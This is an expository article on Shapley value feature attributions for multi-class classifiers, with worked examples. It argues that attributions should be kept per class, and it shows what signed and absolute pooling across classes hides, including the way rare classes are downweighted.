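# Shapley value explanations of multi-class classifiers: aggregating within each class or across classes

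## Multi-class classifiers and Shapley values

A multi-class classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of three or more mutually exclusive classes. For example, it might classify a fruit as an apple, orange or pear, or assign a patient one of several diagnoses. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way of explaining such a model. They divide a number that the model produces among its input features, such as colour or blood pressure, giving each feature a positive or negative share. A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers for every input, so every feature gets $K$ Shapley values, and a feature that supports one class may count against another. Many studies combine these values into one importance score per feature. Whether that makes sense depends on what a Shapley value measures, which can be explained using a single output.

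### Logits, softmax and probabilities

The simplest multi-class model is softmax regression, which *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) builds from $K$ linear combinations of the features, one per class, each with its own weights. Each combination gives a real-valued score for its class, called the logit. Logits are not probabilities because, as *Softmax Regression* points out, they need not sum to one and can be negative.

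The softmax function repairs both defects. (The social scientist R. Duncan Luce invented it in 1959, for models of choice.) If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}.$$

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) breaks softmax into three steps: exponentiate each logit, add up the results, and divide each result by the total. For three classes with logits 1, 0 and −1, the exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which total 4.086, giving probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one, so no class can gain probability unless at least one other loses some.

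A neural network computes its logits in more steps but usually converts them to probabilities with the same function, softmax. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees to get probabilities, without computing logits. We use "class output" to mean either a logit or a probability. The choice of which to explain matters, but the Shapley value is defined the same way for both.

### The Shapley value of one output

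Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the Shapley value with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose we know the profit $v(S)$ for every possible set $S$ of employees and want to decide how much of the total should go to employee $i$. The marginal contribution of $i$ is the rise in profit when $i$ joins the people already there. It depends on who is already there, since a second electrician adds less than the first. Shapley's solution is to have the employees arrive one at a time and average $i$'s marginal contribution over every possible order of arrival.

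Many orders give the same rise, because all that matters is who came before $i$ and not in what sequence. Grouping them gives the usual formula. For a set $D$ of $d$ players,

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of the $d!$ player orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two players, both weights are 1/2. With three, the empty set and the set of both other players get 1/3 each, and the two single-player sets get 1/6 each.

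To explain a classifier, let the features be the players and one class output, for one instance $x$, be the profit. A model isn't a game as it stands, since it needs a value for every feature and can't run on half of them. So $v(S)$ has to be an expectation: the average output when the features in $S$ keep the values they have in $x$ and the others take values from a set of background data,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

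where $f$ is the class output and $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. With every feature present, $v(D)$ is just $f(x)$. With none present, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output over the background data. That average is the baseline. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is then the attribution of feature $i$, its share of the distance between the baseline and the output for this instance.

In an example small enough to work by hand, a fruit classifier uses two yes-or-no features, whether the fruit is red and whether it is round. It gives "apple" a probability of 0.9 if the fruit is red and round, 0.5 if it is only red, 0.3 if it is only round, and 0.1 if it is neither. The background data contain the four combinations in equal numbers. The instance to explain is red and round.

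- With neither feature, the expected output is the average of all four probabilities: $v(\varnothing)=0.45$.
- With colour only, it is the average for red fruit: $v(\{\text{colour}\})=(0.9+0.5)/2=0.7$.
- With shape only, it is the average for round fruit: $v(\{\text{shape}\})=(0.9+0.3)/2=0.6$.
- With both, it is the model's actual output: $v(\{\text{colour},\text{shape}\})=0.9$.

If colour comes first, it raises the output from 0.45 to 0.7, a contribution of 0.25, and shape adds the remaining 0.2. If shape comes first, it contributes 0.15 and colour adds 0.3. Averaging the two orders gives colour $(0.25+0.3)/2=0.275$ and shape $(0.15+0.2)/2=0.175$. They sum to 0.45, the difference between the baseline of 0.45 and the output of 0.9.

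The order makes little difference in this example, but it can make a large one. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, explains a random forest's prediction of whether an eight-year-old boy travelling first class would survive the Titanic. The contributions of his fare and ticket class change sign depending on the order. Their Shapley values are small (0.014 and 0.025, compared with 0.25 for his age), and the chapter warns against reading much into them because the two features interact and separate values don't show this.

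### The four axioms

The averaging may look like one reasonable recipe among many. The usual argument for it is that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies all four of these conditions:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference between the output and the baseline, or $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$ in the notation of Lee (2022). Nothing is left over. (Papers on machine learning often call this local accuracy.)
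- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes $v$, whatever other features are present, gets zero.
- Additivity: if one output is the sum of two others, a feature's attribution for the sum is the sum of its attributions for the two.

Efficiency gives attributions the same unit as the model's output, so an attribution of 0.275 for a probability means 27.5 percentage points. It also lets a reader check the total of the attributions against the model. Additivity lets us explain a model that averages a hundred trees by explaining each tree and averaging the results. Multiplying an output by a constant multiplies its attributions by the same constant, so additivity extends to differences and to any weighted sum of outputs.

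However, the axioms are conditions on the game $v$, not directly on the model, and Chen and colleagues caution against confusing the two. The difference becomes clear when one asks what it means for a feature to be absent.

### Absent features and the choice of baseline

Replacing a feature's value with the value from a single reference instance, often all zeros, takes less computation than any other way of removing the feature. (Some papers use "baseline" for that instance instead of for the average output.) But zero can be an arbitrary value. Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's prediction for the same man under two ways of coding sex. Being male gets an attribution of zero when male is coded as 0, but −10 when an otherwise equivalent model codes male as 1.

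Averaging over background data avoids this, but the choice of data still matters. Suppose the background for the fruit classifier consists only of red fruit, half of it round. The baseline is now 0.7, colour gets an attribution of zero and shape gets 0.2, although neither the model nor the fruit has changed. Both results are correct, but interpreting them requires knowing the background data. The first explains why this fruit looks more like an apple than fruit in general does, and the second why it looks more like an apple than other red fruit does.

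When features are correlated, Shapley values also depend on how the absent features are drawn. The formula for $v(S)$ above draws them from the background data regardless of which features are present, which gives marginal Shapley values. Drawing them only from cases that match the present features gives conditional Shapley values. For example, suppose a second fruit classifier ignores shape and gives "apple" a probability of 0.8 for red fruit and 0.2 for the rest. In the background data, half the fruit is both red and round and the other half is neither. For a red, round fruit, the marginal method attributes the whole 0.3 increase over the average probability to colour and nothing to shape. The conditional method attributes 0.15 to each, because knowing that a fruit is round also tells us that it is red.

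A feature that the model doesn't use can therefore get a conditional attribution as large as that of the only feature it does use. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, since shape changes the conditional $v$. Chen and colleagues describe the same effect in a mortality model, where body mass index gets a high conditional attribution although it isn't an input. They recommend conditional values for studying what information a prediction depends on and marginal values for studying the model's functional form. The marginal version seems more natural for studying how a given classifier distinguishes its classes, but it runs the model on odd combinations of features, such as a heavy person with the body mass index of a light one.

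### SHAP

Lloyd Shapley published his solution in 1953, and Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to individual predictions in 2010. It became popular after Lundberg and Lee (2017) named it SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and released accompanying software. SHAP now refers to both a family of methods and the Python package that implements many of them.

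This family of methods exists because calculating exact Shapley values takes so much computation. The formula uses every subset of the features, and 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient method for every case. One option is to approximate. Kernel SHAP, from the 2017 paper, evaluates the model with various sets of features present and fits a linear regression to the results, weighted so that the coefficients are Shapley values. This works for any model but is slow, and if it uses only a sample of the subsets, its results contain sampling noise.

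The other approach is to exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. Lundberg and Lee note that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. This formula applies to the logits of softmax regression. For decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time. They estimate that low-noise sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for one of their data sets, which has 333 features recorded over 10,745 visits by kidney patients.

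"Exact" here means exact for a given $v$. The tree algorithm, as they describe it, approximates conditional expectations by default and has an option that treats the features as independent. Two people explaining the same forest can therefore get different numbers without either making a mistake. Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms, which differ in how they remove features and how they estimate the result.

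### From one instance to a data set

Everything so far is a local explanation: it concerns one instance. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole data set, and the common way to get one is to combine many local ones. The fruit classifier shows what there is to combine. These are its attributions for all four kinds of fruit, with the original background data and its baseline of 0.45:

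| Fruit | Probability of "apple" | Attribution of colour | Attribution of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 0.9 | +0.275 | +0.175 |
| Red, not round | 0.5 | +0.225 | −0.175 |
| Round, not red | 0.3 | −0.275 | +0.125 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −0.225 | −0.125 |

A plain average down either column is zero. That is no accident of these numbers: over the background data the output is on average equal to the baseline, so by efficiency the average attributions of all the features must add up to zero. In a linear model each of them is zero separately. A plain average is therefore useless as a measure of importance here, and the usual score takes absolute values first. LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, defines the importance of feature $j$ over $n$ instances as

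$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|,$$

where $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for instance $i$. Colour scores 0.25 and shape 0.15. Colour moves the probability of "apple" by 25 percentage points on average, in one direction or the other.

Because the score ignores direction, it doesn't show whether being red counts for or against an apple. It also combines how large an effect is with how common it is, so a feature that shifts every prediction by 0.01 gets the same score as one that shifts one prediction in a hundred by 1 and the rest not at all. Lundberg and colleagues found this problem in a mortality model trained on 14,407 people, where many medical tests had low average scores but were extremely important for a few individuals. They addressed it by plotting a dot for every person instead of a single bar for every feature. Both problems arise even with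 a single output, before any classes are combined.

### Attributions are not causes

An attribution describes the model, but people often read it as a fact about the world. A high attribution for redness in an apple classifier, for example, doesn't mean that redness makes a fruit an apple. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so the true effect of every feature was known. In their model, customers who reported more bugs got higher attributions towards renewal, although in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into one had a negative effect. The pattern arose because the model lacked a variable for how much the customer needed the product, and people who need a product both report its bugs and renew. Discounts had a negative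 relationship with renewal in the model, but their true effect was small and positive.

The attributions correctly reflected what the model had learned, and the model was fine for forecasting renewals. For one feature, the state of the economy, the attributions did match the true effect. Dillon and colleagues explain that this feature was independent of the other features and of any hidden variables. Such independence is unlikely in observational data.

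### Class-wise Shapley values for training data

The phrase "class-wise Shapley values" also has a quite different use. Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-SHAPLEY*, work on data valuation, which asks how much each training example contributes to a classifier's performance. The players in their game are training examples and not features, and the payoff is accuracy on held-out data and not the output for one instance. Earlier methods used overall accuracy. Two training examples from the same class could then get equal values even if one improved accuracy on its own class and the other, perhaps mislabelled, damaged it while helping elsewhere. Schoch and colleagues replace overall accuracy with

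$$v = a_{\text{in}}\cdot e^{a_{\text{out}}},$$

where $a_{\text{in}}$ counts correct predictions within the example's own class and $a_{\text{out}}$ those in all other classes, each as a fraction of the whole held-out set. The result is a score for every training example, useful for finding noisy labels. It contains no information about which features the classifier uses to tell one class from another.

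## Why every class has its own attributions

Explaining all the outputs of a classifier with $K$ classes takes $K$ separate games. Each game has the same features as players but uses a different class's output as the payoff.

### The attribution table

$\phi_{jk}^{(i)}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ to class output $k$ for instance $i$. The attribution table is the array of all these values. With 1,000 instances, 20 features and five classes, it has 100,000 entries.

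Efficiency applies to each class separately. If $f_k$ is the output for class $k$ and $b_k$ is its baseline, then

$$\sum_{j}\phi_{jk}^{(i)}=f_k\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)-b_k .$$

Adding a class's attributions over the features gives a meaningful total for that class. But if the outputs are probabilities, adding a feature's attributions over the $K$ classes always gives zero. The probabilities sum to one whatever the features are, so a game whose payoff is their sum has the same payoff for every coalition of features. Every feature gets zero in that game by the dummy axiom, and by additivity that zero is the sum of the feature's attributions over the classes. Logits need not sum to a constant, so a feature's attributions for them need not sum to zero.

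### A three-class example

Suppose a model has two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its three class outputs are

$$\begin{aligned}
p_A&=\tfrac13+0.10\,x_1-0.06\,x_2,\\
p_B&=\tfrac13-0.10\,x_1-0.06\,x_2,\\
p_C&=\tfrac13+0.12\,x_2.
\end{aligned}$$

There are only four possible instances:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | $p_C$ | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
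| +1 | +1 | 0.373 | 0.173 | 0.453 | C |
| +1 | −1 | 0.493 | 0.293 | 0.213 | A |
| −1 | +1 | 0.173 | 0.373 | 0.453 | C |
| −1 | −1 | 0.293 | 0.493 | 0.213 | B |

To find the attributions for class A, start with neither feature present. Both features average zero, so the expected output is 1/3. If $x_1$ joins first, the expected output becomes $1/3+0.10x_1$. If $x_2$ is already there, $x_1$ moves the output from $1/3-0.06x_2$ to $1/3+0.10x_1-0.06x_2$. The contribution of $x_1$ is $0.10x_1$ in both orders, so that is its attribution. The same reasoning for the other outputs gives, in the order A, B, C,

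$$\phi_1=(0.10,\,-0.10,\,0)\,x_1,\qquad \phi_2=(-0.06,\,-0.06,\,0.12)\,x_2 .$$

*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for linear models with several outputs: a feature's attribution for each output is its weight in that output times the difference between the feature's value and its average. The paper assumes independent, normally distributed features, but the proof only needs the averages of the absent features to stay the same when other features are fixed, which is true here.

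The model assigns the instance with $x_1=+1$ and $x_2=-1$ to class A. The value of $x_1$ raises the probability of A by 10 percentage points, lowers that of B by 10 and does not change that of C. The value of $x_2$ raises the probabilities of A and B by 6 points each and lowers that of C by 12. Together, the two values put A 16 points above its baseline, B 4 below and C 12 below.

The more important feature depends on the class. For A and B it is $x_1$, with attributions of size 0.10 compared with 0.06 for $x_2$, though $x_1$ pushes the two classes in opposite directions. For C it is $x_2$, since $x_1$ has no effect. The model therefore uses $x_2$ to separate C from A and B, and $x_1$ to separate A from B.

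The zero for $x_1$ in class C depends on the features being independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5 and both equal +1, the conditional Shapley values for C are 0.03 for $x_1$ and 0.09 for $x_2$, instead of 0 and 0.12. Biccari and colleagues derive the general formula for correlated, normally distributed features. The formula uses a matrix that depends only on the features' covariances and is the same for every output, so correlation shifts attribution between features within a class but never between classes.

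### Why the difficulty starts at three classes

With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$, and the expected outputs for the two classes also sum to 1 whichever features are present. Each marginal contribution for B is therefore minus the corresponding one for A, so $\phi_{jB}=-\phi_{jA}$. For the red, round fruit in the earlier example, colour and shape had attributions of 0.275 and 0.175 for "apple". For "not an apple" they have −0.275 and −0.175, which together lower the probability from a baseline of 0.55 to 0.1. The attributions for one class determine those for the other, and the features have the same ranking by magnitude for both. The same is true of a two-class model with a single logit, because the logit for one class is minus the logit for the other.

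This symmetry does not hold with three classes. If a feature has an attribution of +0.10 for A, its attributions for B and C must add up to −0.10, but their individual values can vary. In the example, $x_1$ has a positive attribution for A that is offset entirely by B, whereas $x_2$ has a positive attribution for C that is offset equally by A and B. One list of attributions is enough for two classes, but with three, the other two lists cannot be calculated from it.

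### Must each class be treated separately?

SHAP software usually explains a multi-class model one output at a time, so each feature has a vector of $K$ attributions, one per class. Biccari and colleagues prove that the four Shapley axioms require this separation when they apply to the whole vector, a result they call a rigidity theorem. A rule that moved credit between the entries, perhaps because two classes are closely related, would violate at least one of the axioms.

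In the vector version, each entry of $v(S)$ is the difference between one class's expected output when the features in $S$ are present and that class's baseline. Efficiency means that the features' attribution vectors add up to $v(D)$ in every entry. Symmetry, dummy and additivity also apply to whole vectors.

One rule that mixes outputs replaces each feature's attributions for A and B with their average. In the three-class example, $x_1$ would get zero for every class and $x_2$ would keep its original attributions. This rule satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity. But it fails efficiency, because for the instance with $x_1=+1$ and $x_2=-1$, its attributions for A add up to 0.06, while $p_A$ is 0.16 above its baseline.

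The proof that every such rule fails uses simple games, each defined by a set $T$ of $t$ features and one output, say A. The game's value in A is 1 if all the features in $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Its value in every other output is always 0.

1. A feature outside $T$ never changes the payoff, so by the dummy axiom it gets zero in every output.
2. The features in $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same vector $a$.
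3. By efficiency, these vectors add up to the total payoff. So $t\,a=(1,0,\dots,0)$, and each feature in $T$ gets $1/t$ in A and zero everywhere else.

In this game, no credit moves from output A to another output. Every game is a weighted sum of games like it, so by additivity the attributions for A depend only on the payoffs in A. These attributions also satisfy the usual single-output axioms, so they are ordinary Shapley values.

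In the apple classifier, colour alone raises the expected probability for the red, round fruit by 0.25, shape alone by 0.15, and the two together by 0.45. These increases decompose into 0.25 times the game for colour, plus 0.15 times the game for shape, plus 0.05 times the game for the pair. Splitting the pair's 0.05 equally gives 0.275 for colour and 0.175 for shape, the same values as averaging over the orders of arrival.

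A game that changes only A's output can't come from a model whose outputs are probabilities, since any increase in A must be offset by a decrease in other classes. But the argument also works for a game that adds 1 to A and subtracts 1 from B. The same three steps give each feature in $T$ a share of $1/t$ in A and $-1/t$ in B, and every game that probabilities can produce is a sum of games of this type.

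### The biomedical experiment

Biccari and colleagues also ran an experiment on 15,931 samples with 75 inputs, mostly blood measurements and standard clinical variables. After removing inputs that were highly correlated with others, they trained one neural network to predict age, sex and MetSCORE (an index of metabolic risk) together, and a separate network of the same design for each. They estimated Shapley values using 100 background samples and compared the feature importance scores from the joint network with those from the separate ones.

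| Output | Performance of joint network | Performance of separate network | Cosine similarity of importance scores | Rank correlation of importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | $R^2=0.621$ | $R^2=0.653$ | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE | $R^2=0.812$ | $R^2=0.817$ | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | 94.85% accuracy | 94.98% accuracy | 0.974 | 0.864 |

The joint network took 89 seconds to train, compared with 249 seconds for the three separate ones, and it gave very similar explanations. This similarity illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it. The researchers explained each output separately in both cases, so no result could have counted against the theorem. The similarity does show that the joint and separate networks learned similar functions.

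They connect this agreement to their proof that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than some amount, their attributions never differ by more than twice that amount. The bound is correct, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that two models give similar outputs for every input. Also, age, MetSCORE and sex are not competing classes of one classifier. A feature can raise the predicted age without lowering anything else, so the experiment has no equivalent of a feature that helps A at the expense of B.

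### What the axioms leave open

The theorem depends on applying efficiency and additivity to the whole output vector, and Biccari and colleagues describe their result as conditional on this. They write that other axioms might allow joint attributions. For example, one could require efficiency only for a weighted total of the outputs, relax additivity, or introduce preferences among the outputs.

If attributions only had to have the right total over all features and classes together, the rule that averages A and B would satisfy this weaker efficiency axiom, because averaging doesn't change the total. But it would also erase the attributions of $x_1$, the only feature that separates A from B. Anyone who wants to know how the model distinguishes between classes therefore has good reason to require efficiency for each class. Someone who cares about a single quantity derived from the probabilities,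 such as the expected cost of treatment, can explain that quantity directly as one output.

Additivity is controversial even for a single output. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) argues that it makes Shapley values discard too much information. A game with three features as players has seven free values, one for each non-empty set, and the Shapley value reduces them to three, so many different games have the same attributions. The paper proves that any game with three or more players can be altered so that its Shapley values stay the same but the best order for adding players changes. The best order is the one with the largest area under the curve of payoffs as players join. This is a reason to doubt that Shapley values summarise a game well, but not a reason to mix classes, because a nonlinear rule could also treat each class separately.

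Someone who accepts all the axioms can still combine the classes afterwards, because the theorem is about local attributions and a summary of them doesn't have to satisfy the axioms. For instance, *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) first computes Shapley values for each class one-vs-rest, with that class as positive and all the others together as negative. It then adds up the absolute values to get one score per feature, which is a form of absolute pooling. An argument against pooling therefore has to show what the combined score hides or distorts. The three-class example hints at one such problem, since absolute pooling ranks $x_2$ first although $x_1$ matters more for two of the three classes.

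### Do attributions identify the features that matter?

A more radical objection is that Shapley values can be wrong about which features matter to a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, base this on a logical definition of relevance. Some sets of features guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing the prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature.

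Their simplest counterexample has two yes-or-no features and three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4. If $x_1=1$, the model predicts class 3. If $x_1=0$, it predicts class 4 when $x_2=1$ and class 0 when $x_2=0$. The instance to explain has $x_1=x_2=1$, so the model predicts class 3. Only $x_1$ is relevant, since it alone determines whether the model predicts class 3.

Huang and Marques-Silva then calculate Shapley values for the class number, with all four combinations equally likely. The average class number is 2.5 with neither feature present, 3 with $x_1$, 3.5 with $x_2$, and 3 with both. The feature that decides the prediction, $x_1$, contributes +0.5 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is zero. The irrelevant feature, $x_2$, contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.5.

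The obvious reply is that class numbers are only labels. Class 4 isn't one more than class 3, any more than a pear is one more than an orange. If each class instead has its own output, equal to 1 when the model predicts that class and 0 otherwise, the attributions are:

| Output | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Class 3 (predicted) | +0.5 | 0 |
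| Class 4 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Class number | 0 | +0.5 |

For class 3, all the credit now goes to $x_1$. By additivity, each feature's attribution for the class number is the sum of its attributions for the three classes, each multiplied by the number of that class. The attribution of $x_1$ is zero because $3\times0.5$ cancels $4\times(-0.375)$. The counterexample therefore comes from combining classes with arbitrary weights, and it disappears if we look only at the predicted class.

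The critics have adopted a similar solution. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) replace the class number with an output that is 1 if the model predicts the same class as for the original instance and 0 otherwise. They tested this on six small decision trees from earlier work, with 112 instances in total. The SHAP software gave an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one in 43 instances when the output was the class number, and in none with the new output.

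But Létoffé and colleagues point out that the new output doesn't solve the problem in general, because misleading scores also occur in two-class models. Huang and Marques-Silva found that an irrelevant feature had a score larger in absolute value than a relevant one in 151 of 768 instances for a published decision tree that diagnoses meningitis, and in 82 of 486 for another that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. For one patient, age combined with either vomiting or area of residence guarantees the meningitis tree's prediction. Petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, are irrelevant, yet their absence gets an attribution of −0.143, compared with 0.045 each for vomiting and area.

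One defence is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. An attribution measures how a feature moves the expected output while some of the other features are unknown. The absence of petechiae can lower that expectation even if the patient's other features are enough to settle the diagnosis. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this defence because they think people will inevitably be misled if a decisive feature gets a score of zero. They are right that a zero is easy to misread. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example where the output is a quantity, not a label. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1=1$, and otherwise either −0.5 or 1.5, depending on $x_2$. When both features are 1, $x_1$ contributes +0.25 in one order and −0.25 in the other, so its attribution is zero even though it alone guarantees the output.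 A class probability can behave the same way. Class-wise attributions avoid the confusion caused by class numbers, but a zero still doesn't prove that a feature has no influence.

Critics of Shapley values have also softened their position. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws entirely to the choice of $v$ and keeps Shapley's formula. It sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the predicted class, and to 0 otherwise. In the counterexample with classes 0, 3 and 4, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues had already proved that with this $v$ a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. They also proved that computing the scores is NP-hard for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values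 can be computed in polynomial time.

The new scores are never negative and depend only on whether the predicted class stays the same. In the three-class example, when the model assigns an instance to C, $x_2$ gets a score of 1 and $x_1$ gets 0. When it assigns an instance to A, both features get 0.5, because neither is enough without the other. These scores correctly identify the features that secure each prediction, but only the attributions for all three classes together show that $x_1$ separates A from B while $x_2$ separates both from C.

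## What is lost when contributions are pooled across classes

Ranking features by a single number requires combining each feature's $K$ attributions. Signed pooling sums the attributions, and absolute pooling sums their absolute values. For probabilities, signed pooling gives every feature a score of zero. Absolute pooling gives a usable score, but features with very different effects can get the same score.

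### Signed pooling always gives zero

The axioms already imply that a feature's attributions for the class probabilities add up to zero. The Shapley formula proves this directly and makes clear how little the result assumes. Let $v_k(S)$ be the expected probability of class $k$ when the features in $S$ are present. The probabilities sum to one for every input, even for the odd combinations of features that the marginal method creates. Their expected values therefore also sum to one, whatever $S$ is, and

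$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_{jk}=\sum_{S}w_S\Bigl[\sum_{k}v_k(S\cup\{j\})-\sum_{k}v_k(S)\Bigr]=\sum_{S}w_S\,(1-1)=0,$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of features without $j$, and $w_S$ is the usual Shapley weight.

By additivity, summing a feature's Shapley values across classes gives its Shapley value for the sum of the class probabilities, which is always 1. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains classifiers of financial text, uses the same property to explain the difference between two class probabilities.

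The proof holds for any model, instance and set of background data, and for both marginal and conditional Shapley values. In the three-class example, the attributions of $x_1$ add up to $0.10-0.10+0=0$ and those of $x_2$ to $-0.06-0.06+0.12=0$. They cancel within each instance, before any averaging over a data set. If software reports a total that is clearly not zero, either the values explain an output other than probabilities, such as logits, or the software used separate random samples for each class.

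Summing a feature's attributions over only some of the classes gives useful information. By additivity, its attributions for A and B sum to its attribution for the event "A or B". In the example, this is $-0.12\,x_2$ for $x_2$ and zero for $x_1$, which is right because $x_1$ only shifts probability between A and B. Including C gives the attribution for "A, B or C", which is zero for every feature because the event always has probability one.

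### What absolute pooling leaves out

Absolute pooling avoids the cancellation. Over $n$ instances, the score of feature $j$ is

$$P_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|\phi_{jk}^{(i)}\bigr|.$$

Some papers also divide by $K$, which doesn't change the ranking.

In the example, summing across classes gives $x_1$ a score of $0.10+0.10+0=0.20$ and $x_2$ a score of $0.06+0.06+0.12=0.24$, so $x_2$ ranks first. But $x_1$ matters more for classes A and B, so the pooled ranking is correct only for class C, where $x_1$ contributes nothing.

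The disagreement can be worse with more classes. Suppose a classifier has eleven classes, and feature $u$ has an attribution of 0.10 for one of them and −0.01 for each of the other ten. Feature $w$ has no effect on the class that $u$ supports, but has attributions of 0.015 for five of the others and −0.015 for the remaining five. The pooled scores are 0.20 for $u$ and 0.15 for $w$, although $w$ matters more for ten of the eleven classes. Pooling can't reverse the order of two features in every class, since a feature that scores higher in every class also has a higher total.

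The pooled score also hides what a feature does. All of these patterns have a total of 0.24:

| Attribution for A | Attribution for B | Attribution for C | Effect of the feature's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 | Favours A over B |
| −0.12 | +0.12 | 0 | Favours B over A |
| 0 | +0.12 | −0.12 | Favours B over C |
| +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.06 | Favours A over both B and C |

The pooled score doesn't show whether a feature supports a class or counts against it, because reversing the signs of all the contributions leaves the total unchanged. It also doesn't show which classes the feature affects, because the total is the same when the same contributions belong to different classes. Pooling hides the pattern across classes too, so with three classes, a feature that separates two and has no effect on the third can get the same score as one that separates one class from the other two.

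Absolute values hide whether a feature raises or lowers a model's output. For a single output, a plot with a dot for every instance, coloured by the feature's value, can show this direction. Such a plot can't do so for a score pooled across classes, because a feature that raises the probability of one class must lower that of another.

### Why rare classes count for little

Absolute pooling gives each class equal weight in the formula, but not in practice. Suppose a model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If class $c$ makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the instances, its predicted probability $p_c$ then averages $\pi$, which is also its baseline. The average distance between $p_c$ and $\pi$ is largest when the model always predicts either 0 or 1, since pushing predictions outwards while keeping their average fixed can only increase that distance.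 In this extreme case, a fraction $\pi$ of the instances lie $1-\pi$ above the baseline and the rest lie $\pi$ below it. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,|p_c-\pi|\;\le\;\pi(1-\pi)+(1-\pi)\pi\;=\;2\pi(1-\pi).$$

For a class with a frequency of 1%, the limit is 0.0198. At 50% it is 0.5, about 25 times as high.

This limits the combined effect of all the features. If the features are independent, or if the attributions are conditional Shapley values, the same limit applies to the mean absolute attribution of each feature. In both cases, a marginal contribution is the change in the expected probability after learning one more feature. If the expected probability was $m$ before, the average size of the change is at most $2m(1-m)$, and the average of this bound over the instances is at most $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Marginal Shapley values for correlated features can exceed the limit because they also depend on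 the model's predictions for combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data.

If a model recognises a disease affecting 1% of patients solely from a medical test that identifies it perfectly, the test's mean absolute attribution for that disease is 0.0198. The other diagnoses lose whatever probability the disease gains, and vice versa, so if they all rise or fall together, they contribute another 0.0198, bringing the test's pooled score to 0.0396. A feature that shifts two percentage points of probability between two common diagnoses for every patient scores 0.04 and ranks above the test.

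Averaging over instances is part of the reason the test for the rare disease ranks low, and this happens with a single output too. SHAP's documentation page *beeswarm plot* notes that ordering features by mean absolute value emphasises broad average impact. But the test would still come first in a class-wise summary for the disease, because averaging would limit every feature in the same way. Pooling ranks the test against features that contribute to more common classes.

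### Four biomedical studies

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 use absolute pooling. *Protein-based Diagnosis and Analysis of Co-pathologies Across Neurodegenerative Diseases* (Xu, Western and colleagues, 2025) uses proteins in spinal fluid or blood plasma to distinguish healthy people from patients with any of four brain diseases. *EMMA-STRAT* (Patel, Salumets and Modhukur, 2026) classifies endometrial tumours into four molecular subtypes. *Conditional spatial classification of expert-confirmed interictal epileptiform discharge epochs* (Plabon, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) classifies four-second brain recordings that contain epileptic discharges by where on the scalp the discharges appear. *Robustness of nutrient-based NOVA food classification under profile-separated nested validation* (Gören, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses nutrients to predict how processed a food is.

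All four average the absolute attributions over both instances and classes:

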